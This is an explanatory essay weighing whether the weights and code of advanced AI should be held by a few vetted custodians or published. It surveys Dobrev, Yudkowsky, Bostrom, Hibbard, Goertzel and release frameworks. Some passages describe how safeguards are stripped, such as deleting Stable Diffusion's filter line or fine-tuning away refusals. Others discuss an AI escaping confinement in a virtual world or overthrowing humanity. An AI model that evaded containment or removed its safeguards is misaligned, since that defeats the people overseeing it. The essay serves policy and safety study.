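# Limiting the core code of advanced AI to a few qualified people, or publishing it

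## What the core code of an AI is, and what restricting it means

The core code of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is everything a person needs to run, alter or rebuild it. Some developers publish much of their core code for anyone to download, while others keep it on their own servers and charge people to use the system. People who study AI have disagreed for years about which approach is right as systems grow more capable. Some want a small group of qualified people to hold the core code of the most powerful systems. Others want developers to publish it, because they think secrecy concentrates power, hides errors and mostly serves the companies that own the code.

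The word "code" is slightly misleading in this debate. Programmers write an ordinary program, such as a web browser, line by line, and anyone who has that code has the program. The systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals contain fairly little such code. Most of their ability comes from the weights, a huge file of numbers that no person wrote.

### How developers make a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with a weight for the strength of each connection between them. Developers first gather and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other material. They then run a training program that feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage lasts weeks or months and occupies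 tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a cheaper stage called fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones, partly to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Last, they build a product around the model, with a chat window, filters on what goes in and comes out, and tools such as web search.

Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the cost of matching older systems falls quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a developer in 2026 could spend single-digit millions to replicate a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. Secrecy about any given level of ability therefore delays others, but probably not for long.

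### What a holder can do with each part

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists the parts of an AI system and what access to each would allow. It says that trained weights alone allow nothing. Using them also requires the architecture, which is the code that specifies how the layers connect, and inference code, which passes an input through the weights to produce an output. But anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run or fine-tune the model for a tiny fraction of what training cost, because inference code is easy to replace. Programmers can write their own or have a language model write it, and their version need not match the original.

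So a developer who publishes the weights but withholds the program that runs them protects very little. Safeguards in that program are also easy to remove. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of its inference code.

Running a downloaded model still takes hardware and some skill. Seger and colleagues judged that a graduate-level course in machine learning would give someone enough knowledge to fine-tune a model, though experience helps when training goes wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

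Someone with the training code can rebuild the architecture and train it from scratch if they also have data and a very large number of chips. Few organisations have that many chips, so training code without weights is of limited use to an individual. Outsiders can search the training data for bias, private information or dangerous material, and a rich enough organisation can use the data and code to train its own version. Even a small item, such as a list of the best training settings, saves a newcomer an expensive search.

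Developers also have methods that they never publish. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes some that fit into a few sentences of conversation and others that run to tens of thousands of lines of code. According to the study, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It also notes that a stolen weight file gives a thief a working model that day, while a stolen training method gives him no model but lets him build better ones for years if he also has chips, data and engineers.

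The last part is the software, called scaffolding or a harness, that turns a model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It gives the model memory, a web browser and other tools, and runs it in a loop of planning and acting. Some harnesses, such as OpenCode and OpenHands, are free, but *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that their users still have to pay for access to the best models. A harness can't do anything without a model, but a good one can help a small team get more out of a model that is already public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore count harnesses among the methods a developer may want to protect.

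### Why early writers spoke of source code

The older literature treats AI as a text that somebody writes. Dobrev (2018), in *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project*, describes AI as a computer program based on an algorithm. He argues that inventing the algorithm takes brilliance, but that coding it is a technical task once a detailed article describes it. He therefore wanted to restrict the articles as well as the programs, and proposed classified journals with vetted readers, on the Soviet model. *Unethical Research* (2016) also frames the question as whether source code should be open or closed. It concedes that open code could help people without technical sophistication turn a safe AI into a harmful one, but adds that if more people read the code, more people could fix its faults.

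Guarding the idea behind advanced AI would make little sense, because the transformer, the basic design of most leading models, has been public for years. Outsiders lack the money, chips and data to train such a model. All Things Open, an outlet for open-source software developers, explained in 2024 that source code gives explicit instructions, whereas training data shape a model through patterns and leave learned weights behind. These weights are the product of all the spending on training, and a 2024 RAND report on protecting them called them "the crown jewels" of a developer's work. They are also easy to copy, since a model with a trillion weights fits on an ordinary hard drive.

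Dobrev's description still fits the unpublished methods, which are one part of the core code. He also noted that a program is only text without a computer to run it, and suggested that states might have to license computers.

### The range of access

Developers have more choices than publishing everything or nothing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them in six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale. The table simplifies both scales.

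| Form of access | What outsiders receive | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few demonstrations | Everything, including whether anyone knows the model exists |
| Hosted access through an app | Answers to their requests | Accounts, filters, usage records, updates, withdrawal |
| Hosted access through a programming interface | Use inside their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | The same, plus inspection of the data customers use for fine-tuning |
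| Gated download | The weights, for selected people | The choice of first recipients |
| Open weights | The weights, for everyone | Licence terms |
| Full open source | Weights, code and information about the data, free to use and change | Almost nothing |

Developers lose the most control when they go from hosting a model to letting people download its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, notice unusual activity, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse, or retire the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. Users of a hosted model still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, but the developer can notice and respond.

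Gated downloads have a poor record as a compromise between restricting a model and publishing it. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, but the weights leaked onto the internet a week later. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical barrier for downloadable models because recipients can pass the files on, though she thinks it still slows sharing.

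Developers can also spread a release over time. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. Stable Diffusion's developers first tried hosting the model themselves, but its weights leaked 12 days later.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong, because the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* also requires the developer to supply the code used to produce the weights and information about the data. Some licences also restrict who may use a model and how. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, excludes companies with over 700 million monthly users and forbids using the model's output to train other language models.

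The distinction matters little for misuse but more for outside scrutiny. Weights are enough to run and modify a model, and licences bind only people who respect them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. But a researcher with only the weights can test the model without being able to reproduce it or check what went into its training.

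### Why publishing weights cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model at any time, but nobody can undo the release. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take down a file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards this as a real barrier to casual users. A determined person will still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere, quite possibly in another country. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

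Flaws are also harder to repair once a model's weights are published. A host can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can only issue a new version and hope that people install it, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

This asymmetry gives some reason to wait when a model's dangers are unclear. The strength of that reason depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding another prevents little harm, and open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. But a series of releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk may together add a lot.

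### Custodians and approved users

Proposals to limit AI to "qualified people" can mean making them custodians, who hold the core code, or approved users, who are vetted and may use a restricted model through hosted access but never receive its weights. Dobrev's vetted readers would be custodians. The organisations in the top tier of Toh and Jain's scheme would be approved users, with identity checks and usage records. Anthropic's restricted access to its Claude Mythos model worked similarly.

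A host can cut off an approved user who turns out to be dishonest, and may have records of what the user did, but a dishonest custodian can take a copy of the model. A developer could therefore admit thousands of approved users while keeping the number of custodians very small. More people would then use the model, but the custodians would still decide who gets access and on what terms, so this would do little to reassure people who object to secrecy because it concentrates power.

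### Three reasons for secrecy

Developers and governments keep core code secret for public safety, commercial advantage and state security. Seger and colleagues argue that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Companies that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model also don't want competitors to get it for free. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property alongside misuse as reasons developers hold back training code. On state security, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that adversaries of the United States can adapt published models even if they lack the resources to build their own, which may weaken export controls on chips.

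These reasons often support the same restriction, so the restriction alone doesn't show which reason is behind it. In some cases, though, they support different decisions. The owner of a method that halves the cost of training has an obvious commercial reason to hide it, and a government may not want a rival state to learn it. It is far less clear that hiding it would make the public any safer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the spread of general improvements like this usually hurts the company that made them, while the effect on society is contested. The reasons also differ on whom to keep out. Letting a competitor's safety team examine a model under supervision would plainly be a commercial concern, but safety alone would be no reason to refuse.

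### The ignorant and the malicious

Dobrev fears two kinds of disaster, which he names after nuclear ones: Hiroshima for the deliberate kind, and Chernobyl for the kind caused by stupidity and negligence. He writes that a child cannot build a machine gun but can fire one, and that a published AI would likewise give great power to people who could never have made it.

Tse and colleagues also distinguish misuse from accident, with evidence closer to present systems. A malicious user removes the safeguards on purpose, while a careless one can damage them without noticing, because fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. Once one skilled person has removed the safeguards and posted the result, other users, malicious or careless, can run the altered model without that skill. The very largest models are expensive to run, so the malicious users to worry about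 are mainly well-resourced ones.

Someone who means no harm will usually read a warning, install a fix, and retest the safeguards after fine-tuning if told to. Dobrev would go further and require AI researchers to meet formal requirements, as doctors do. A competence exam might well stop a careless hobbyist, but a well-trained saboteur would pass it. To stop a saboteur, a developer needs measures that work without his cooperation, such as identity checks and the power to cut off access, and these require hosting the model. If the weights are going to be public anyway, one option is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which models trained this way resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better than models with defences added afterwards, though the filtering may also remove some useful abilities.

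## The argument for entrusting the code to a few qualified people

In 2018, Dobrev, a researcher at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, argued for restricting the code. He was answering people who wanted AI to be open, including President Emmanuel Macron of France, whose interview with *WIRED* had appeared on 31 March that year. Dobrev suspects that Macron meant open ownership. He agrees that everyone should share in what AI produces, but not that everyone should see how it works. He writes that citizens can own a nuclear power plant through the state without being able to take the drawings and build one in their backyards.

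### Dobrev's premises

Dobrev's argument depends on the size of the possible harm. He thinks people would not survive losing control of an AI far cleverer than any human, because it would beat us as surely as a car beats a runner. By comparison, he writes, even a nuclear war would leave a couple of villages standing. If he is right, nobody would be able to learn from the first accident.

Dobrev doesn't think an agreement not to build AI would work, because some researchers would refuse to sign it and others would break it. Researchers could lock an AI in a virtual world and tell it nothing about the real one. Dobrev considers this safe, but such an AI couldn't forecast the weather or wash the dishes, and sooner or later someone would give in to temptation and let it out. An AI that received information about the real world might escape by itself, as a human guarded by apes would. The remaining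 option is to build an AI that doesn't want to harm people, which Dobrev thinks reasonable and responsible researchers would manage.

Publishing the code would give everyone else the same power, making both deliberate and accidental disasters more likely. The child in Dobrev's machine-gun comparison could order a published AI to kill everybody he dislikes. Dobrev also gives the example of teenagers who break into computers, mostly using security flaws that someone else found and published. He adds that a teenager clever enough to find a flaw himself would probably be too responsible to do damage with it. He gives no evidence for this, and it is doubtful, since criminals and spies find flaws too. If skill and responsibility don't go together, restricting the code to clever people gives little protection.

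Anyone could submit an article to Dobrev's classified journals, and reviewers would decide how many vetted readers could see it. He wants open submission because researchers who were shut out would keep posting their work on websites. In exchange for keeping their work secret, authors would get a date stamp and a guarantee that nobody could steal the credit. They would pay about a dollar per article or page, so that nobody could flood the journals.

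These journals would control who reads about a dangerous method, but not the author who discovered it, whom nobody has vetted. The scheme works only if he prefers the respect of a small circle to money or public fame.

Besides licensing researchers like doctors, Dobrev would lock computers so that they run only approved programs, as many smartphones already do. He expects all computers to work this way one day, with severe punishment for owning an unlocked one. But locking every laptop would do little to stop people from training a leading model, which takes a data centre. It could stop them from running a small published model, but only if computers were locked everywhere the file had spread. Aguirre (2025), in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, mentions the narrower measure of tracking and controlling powerful AI chips.

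### Who decides when to launch

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the best-known opponents of open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most tasks as well as a human expert. His objection is largely about time. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which he drafted in 2017, describes what a project to build AGI would need. In a 2017 strategy summary, which his colleague Rob Bensinger quoted in the discussion below the draft, MIRI wrote that such a project needs strong security, trustworthy command and "research closure", which means keeping results inside the project. It also needs a long enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety, and it would lose that lead at once if it published its code.

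The draft appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum where people had been making a related argument for years. While only one project has a nearly finished AGI, that project alone decides whether the safety measures are good enough to launch. Once it shares the code, every recipient makes that decision separately, and some may change the system's goals to suit themselves. The hastiest recipient then launches first, however careful the others are. On this view, trustworthy outsiders could still study the code, but only in a place where they couldn't take it away with them.

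The argument assumes that the recipients have enough computers to run the system and that the first launch matters a great deal. Being first would matter less if careful holders could later contain the damage from a hasty launch.

### The unilateralist's curse

Many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did. He reportedly thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to illustrate how, when any member of a group can take an action alone, the member with the most favorable view of it decides for everyone. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody badly overestimates the value of a harmful action, even if all of them mean well.

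If n people hold the code of a dangerous AI, and each has an independent probability p of wrongly launching it, then all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one launches it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of holders | Chance of a wrongful launch if p is 1% | Value of p that keeps the chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | about 0.01% |

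If ten times as many people hold the code, each of them has to be about ten times as reliable to keep the total risk the same. Vetting is unlikely to achieve this, because a growing group usually admits the people it knows best first.

The value of p need not reflect bad character. In the model Bostrom and colleagues use, each person estimates the value of the action honestly but with a random error. If the action's net harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. People who understood this would require a larger expected benefit before acting, and a still larger one as the group grew.

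Another remedy is to take away each person's power to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest member decide would lift the curse, though the group would then depend entirely on that person's judgement. They think a majority vote does better. If five custodians each have a 1% chance of being wrong and any of them can launch alone, the chance of a wrongful launch is 4.9%. If three of the five must agree, it falls to about one in 100,000.

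Joint control therefore improves safety much more than keeping the group small, at least in this model. But it works only if no custodian has a complete copy to run elsewhere. Vetoes can also block beneficial releases. If each of 100 custodians could veto such a release, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly doing so, they would block it 63.4% of the time.

### When holders make the same mistakes

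The 63.4% figure depends on the holders' errors being independent. If all 100 holders always reach the same judgement, the risk is 1%. If they form ten independent groups whose members always agree, it is 9.6%. Real holders fall between full independence and full agreement, so the formula overstates the risk when they share advisers, information or training.

This seems to favour a small group of similar, carefully vetted people, who would seldom produce a lone dissenter. But their similarity also makes their votes less useful. Five custodians who always agree have a 1% chance of a wrongful launch even if the rules require a majority. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but that shared optimism raises the danger even with a single holder, because it increases p. Colleagues at a company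 that stands to profit from a launch could easily share that optimism. A group of custodians should therefore include people who are likely to make different mistakes, and a vetting process that looks for one kind of reliable person will tend to exclude them.

Developers face the same problem with each other. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 model carried a potentially high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and kept its weights private. Özcan and colleagues report that by July an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was scoring higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the risk that worried Anthropic, so the higher scores don't prove that DeepSeek's model was dangerous. But Anthropic could not stop another developer from publishing a model of similar general ability by keeping its own private.

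### Whether acting alone is usually harmful

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that many people have done good by defying the majority, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. The essay argues that dissenters already face punishment, loss of funding and pressure from friends, so another rule in favour of conformity would mostly slow progress. It also questions whether well-meaning people acting alone are a major danger with weapons technology, where the harms are widely understood. A reader comments below the essay that the model assumes everybody wants the common good, which often isn't true.

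Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical point. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so hostile to dissent that some extra unilateral action helped.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a better test of when the curse matters, which is whether anything will catch the mistake later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials are designed to find them. Armstrong thinks extra caution is necessary with rare catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups. Publishing a very dangerous model would fit his description, because nobody could withdraw it after finding the mistake. The successes of past dissenters are weak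 evidence about such a decision.

The essay is right, though, that people who want restrictions should identify the harm they expect. The formula gives the chance that somebody launches a harmful system, but it can't show that a particular system is harmful.

### Restricting only the most capable systems

In September 2026, Toh and Jain proposed sorting AI systems into tiers and ruling out public weights only in the highest one.

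| Tier | Purpose | Users | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teaching and learning | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Open |
| 2 | Research and development | Broad access at the lower end, identified users at the upper end | Open or gated |
| 3 | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not public |

They rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the domain it works in, and its declared use and demonstrated safety. Each rating gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one applies. An assistant sold to schools would belong in tier 3 if it could run for long periods with authority to act in the outside world, even if its other ratings were low. The developer can't lower the tier by calling the assistant educational. Safety tests can also change the terms of access. For open weights, the important test is whether the safeguards survive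 hostile fine-tuning.

Toh and Jain write their rule on access as X ≤ B, where X is how widely people may use a system and B is the widest access its risks permit. B must not rise as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and it reaches zero at a ceiling above which nobody should build the system. They give no numbers for B, so the hard decisions about how much access a given risk permits are still to be made. They also accept that their scheme concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers abroad will publish anyway. They expect the scheme to make the spread of the most capable systems rarer and more expensive.

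The idea has support among people who are very worried about AI. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers should publish every model they can, except those that carry severe risks, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He also wanted a framework for knowing who can train the most powerful systems.

Tiers improve on Dobrev's scheme, under which a student would need permission to read about an ordinary algorithm. They leave most research unrestricted and limit the dispute to a few systems. But somebody still has to decide which systems are too dangerous and who is qualified to use them.

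### How dangerous the code has to be

Dobrev assumes that a loss of control would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a similar view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Dobrev's comparison with cars and runners doesn't settle any of these. The fact that a car is faster than a runner doesn't show that an AI more intelligent than people could get everything it needs to defeat those trying to stop it.

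Dangers short of human extinction could also justify restriction. If a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, that might be reason enough to keep its weights private. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues that a released AGI would give terrorists and hostile states the expertise that leading governments have now. He grants that AGI could help defenders too, but thinks the United States and its allies would gain little because they already have excellent physicists and virologists. This is plausible for weapons research but less convincing for computer security, where a hospital or a small company may have no expert at all.

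The argument also depends on secrecy making it harder for others to build dangerous AI. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes conditions under which many people could build an unsafe AGI before anybody builds a safe one. They include safe AGI being much harder to build than unsafe AGI, progress depending more on software than on computing power, and organisations being unable to keep software secret for long. Restricting code would help most if good software were the main obstacle, but poor security would then weaken the custodians' control too. If computing power is the main obstacle, governments would do better to control chips and data centres, although developers would still have to protect the weights of trained models.

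For those who take the most extreme position, entrusting the code to custodians is not enough. Aguirre says nobody should develop AGI until they can definitely keep it under control. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky now regards an international treaty that shuts such systems down as the only meaningful success. Their reasoning is hard to reject if one accepts Dobrev's first premise, because an AI that nobody can control would be just as dangerous in a licensed laboratory. The argument for custodians is strongest for systems that a few careful people could run safely but many others would misuse.

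### Who counts as qualified

Dobrev wants AI researchers to be smart, reasonable and responsible, without criminal intentions or inferiority complexes. An examiner can test knowledge and look for a criminal record. The other qualities are much harder to measure, and an inferiority complex is a strange reason to exclude someone.

His comparison with doctors has limits. Medical examiners know a good deal about what competent doctors do, and patients' results help to expose bad ones, but nobody has comparable experience of controlling an AI cleverer than its makers. Bensinger wrote in the 2022 discussion of Yudkowsky's draft that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their own research on the problem had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue themselves. If people who had worked on it for years didn't know how to make AGI safe, an examiner could not certify that anyone else did.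 A licence could still require useful habits, such as testing a system before release and reporting accidents.

Intentions are harder to check than knowledge. Dobrev himself says malice is relative, because everyone who makes weapons believes they are useful. An interviewer looking for people who mean harm would therefore miss many of the people Dobrev fears. He also says that neither Hiroshima nor Chernobyl would have happened if responsible people had controlled nuclear technology. But the Hiroshima bomb came from a secret military programme, and Chernobyl was a state plant with trained operators, so restricting access did not by itself put responsible people in charge.

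Vetting can also admit someone who is honest and competent but disagrees with his superiors. Daniel Ellsberg had a high security clearance when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Many people think he was right, but his case matters to the design of a custodian scheme because he had passed the checks and still acted alone. A custodian who disapproved of secrecy might do the same with a model's weights.

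If dangerous applicants were rare, even a good test would reject many more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose ten of 10,000 applicants are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. It would turn away about 500 harmless applicants and still admit one dangerous one. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Admitting that person as a custodian would be a much more serious mistake than admitting him as an approved user, whose account the developer could close.

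### Who checks the checkers

Toh and Jain consider leaving the choice of tier to developers, regulators or an independent body. Developers are fast, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have legal authority but tend to be slow and to use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators of the kind national AI safety institutes could provide, with an international standards body to coordinate them.

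Özcan and colleagues also want the safety institutes to set risk thresholds, but they observed in 2025 that the institutes had different priorities. Britain's institute focused on the most advanced models and Singapore's more on particular applications, while the future of the American institute was uncertain. These differences recreate the unilateralist's curse among states. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, if everyone obeys national law, the country with the most favorable view of a risky project is the most likely to permit it. Without an international agreement, a strict institute can protect the world only from developers in its own country.

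Dobrev's classified journals would rely on reviewers to decide who may read each discovery, though he describes the reviewers of scientific journals as anonymous, unaccountable and possibly jealous or stupid. He would have reviewers sign their opinions, as literary critics do. That wouldn't help much in a secret journal, because only the few people cleared to read an article could tell whether the reviewer had judged it well.

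Stranger still, he says he doesn't mind secret agents entering his computer, because they are responsible people who leave no trace. In his conclusion he admits that they are "not always good-minded" and that the worst bandits are usually serving or former officers. He then makes the weaker claim that they are more responsible than teenagers, though perhaps not responsible enough, and says society should control the secret services and see that only the right people work there. He would also give them official access to everyone's computers, to replace the hidden access he believes they already have.

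That admission defeats the original reason for trusting them. Official access would be better than hidden access, because courts and parliaments can supervise powers set out in law. But Dobrev doesn't say who would choose the right people, or how anyone outside a secret service would find out that it had chosen the wrong ones. His list of avoidable disasters includes a group using AI to oppress everyone else, and the custodians of the only advanced AI would be well placed to do that. To prevent it, outsiders would need to see enough of the custodians' decisions to judge them, and have the power to dismiss the custodians.

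## The argument for publishing the code

Like Dobrev, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worried about who would supervise the people in charge of advanced AI, but he reached the opposite conclusion. His essay *Open Source AI*, from about 2007, argues that the designers should publish their design.

Hibbard compares AI designers and the people who fund them to company managers, who act for the owners and may cheat them. The usual protection is to make the managers' decisions visible. He thinks that because a superhuman AI would affect everyone, its designers represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", so humanity should see what they are building. But the code would show only what the designers had built. Someone looking for corruption would learn more from contracts, minutes and records of who used the system for what, and a parliament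 could demand those without making anyone publish code.

Hibbard also wanted many people to look for errors. Yudkowsky hoped at the time to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to humans as it changed itself. Another researcher, Shane Legg, had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Hibbard thought this ruled out Yudkowsky's proof, since an AI must act on its intentions in that world. Without a proof, he wrote, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design. Even a proof would need outside readers, because mathematicians make mistakes and somebody has to check that the real program meets the conditions in the proof.

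Nobody can tell whether a model meets a safety condition by reading a trillion weights. Outsiders can still test the model, and more thoroughly if they have its weights and training data, so Hibbard's argument now applies to those as well as the code. The argument doesn't strictly require publication, though, because independent reviewers could examine a model on the developer's premises, provided the developer didn't pick only friendly reviewers.

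Third, Hibbard hoped that openness would set a cooperative tone in politics and reassure the public that experts they trust were taking part. His evidence is his experience with Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions, which he made open source in 1989. None of his fears about doing so came true, and the users were generous and helpful, unlike the mistrustful users of a proprietary system in his department. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and few people would have had a reason to fight over Vis5D.

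One objection is that malicious people would use the code too. He answers that good people must build better AI and use it to stop them. He expected progress to be gradual and democratic governments to have more technological resources than anyone else. Private companies now build the leading models, so governments may have less power to organise such a defence than he assumed.

He is more convincing about nuclear and biological weapons, where he accepts that secrecy has arguably helped. Those weapons only kill and destroy, so the few who control them lose a great deal by using them. A small group with sole control of advanced AI could use it every day to become richer and more powerful, and could also stop others from building their own.

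### Goertzel's defence

In 2016 Hibbard, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and several colleagues published an article and a petition for transparent AI. Many readers objected that bad people would get hold of AGI. Goertzel (2016) concedes in *Transparent AGI* that it might be safer to leave any particular AGI with a chosen group. He says this depends on how good the group is, how many dangerous people are around, how much computing power the system needs, and whether the rest of the world would start a fight over being shut out.

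His main reply is that the choice between open and closed development also affects the sort of AGI people build. He expects a large and varied community to notice risks that a company overlooks because it is thinking about its product. The public might therefore have to choose between a sturdier AGI that anyone can use and a worse one that a closed group owns. Openness would make a nasty group more likely to get an AGI, but it would make a well-meaning or merely commercial group less likely to cause a disaster with a bad one.

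The argument depends on whether open development produces a safer system, and Goertzel says only that he strongly suspects it does. His model is Linux, the open-source operating system, but volunteers can't contribute to a training run on tens of thousands of chips one piece at a time, as they can to Linux. He also cites OpenAI as a well-funded open project that big companies couldn't buy. In hindsight this is a poor example, because OpenAI now keeps the weights of its leading models private.

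Goertzel says that if AGI turned out to depend on one simple trick, a trustworthy group might do well to hide it. If it took years of work on many components, he thinks the secret would leak anyway, because companies have staff turnover and governments have spies. Current AI is somewhere in between. Its basic design is public and the improvements are numerous, as in his second case, but a developer can secure a single file of weights more easily than its employees' knowledge.

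### Bostrom's separate verdicts

Hibbard and Goertzel defend openness as a whole. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) considers each kind of information a developer might share separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

| What the developer shares | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the near term, probably harmful shortly before very advanced AI arrives | Spreads useful methods, but shrinks the leader's lead |
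| Data | Much the same as for code | Also raises privacy problems, and many data sets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if they reveal little else | Outsiders can help, and every developer can use the results |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and helps projects whose goals many people share |

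In the short term, Bostrom favours almost any increase in openness. Copying software costs next to nothing, so publication lets more people use existing methods. The longer-term effect on research is harder to predict. Companies have less reason to look for ideas they can't profit from, but they also repeat less of each other's work, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom guesses that a developer who voluntarily publishes basic research speeds up progress, but he can't tell whether a rule forcing everyone to publish would do so.

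He thinks faster progress would probably be good for a while, for instance if self-driving vehicles prevented many of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths a year. Whether it is good in the long term depends more on people's values. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligent AI soon, if it could greatly reduce the death rate. Someone who cares equally about future generations would accept a delay to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that leaves no future generations.

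Bostrom doesn't expect openness to change the speed of progress much. Like Yudkowsky, he worries more that the leading developer would lose the time it needs for safety work. Building and testing the controls might take six months after everything else is ready. The developer would also lose the option of using a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, because only a developer with a large lead could accept that handicap.

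He was writing about source code and algorithms, and assumed that developers who shared them would still differ in computing power and data. Publishing weights also gives everyone the product of the leader's computing power and data. But rivals would still need their own chips to train the next model.

Openness makes it less likely that one developer keeps all the benefits of AI, which was among the reasons Elon Musk gave for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom points out that it could also help a small group win. Suppose an AI requires three new ideas, and a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any given one in the time available. By his formula, a team of ten has about a 63% chance. The team is then about 290 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three, but if two have already been published, it is less than seven times as likely to find the third. Small groups still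 need computing power, so published ideas help them most when that isn't the main obstacle.

He also doesn't trust a large number of AIs to keep each other in check. Developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw. Some weapons may also be much easier to use than to defend against, such as an engineered microorganism that wrecks the natural environment. If many independent groups could make such a weapon, one of them eventually would. This is a serious problem for Hibbard's plan to have good AIs restrain bad ones.

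Bostrom agrees with Hibbard that outsiders are useful for safety, and gives a better reason. Developers can fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its performance, because they get more objective feedback on performance. Outsiders also have less to gain from making the product more powerful. Bostrom warns that most groups will believe they are unusually altruistic, which weakens a closed group's argument that outsiders would only dilute its altruistic efforts.

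A developer could publish its code while AI is weak and stop when AI becomes dangerous. This would bring most of the early benefits without the race in the later stages, but it would remove much of the protection against monopoly, because nobody could rely on the developer to share the AI that mattered most. In the 2017 journal article that presented this analysis, Bostrom favoured partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

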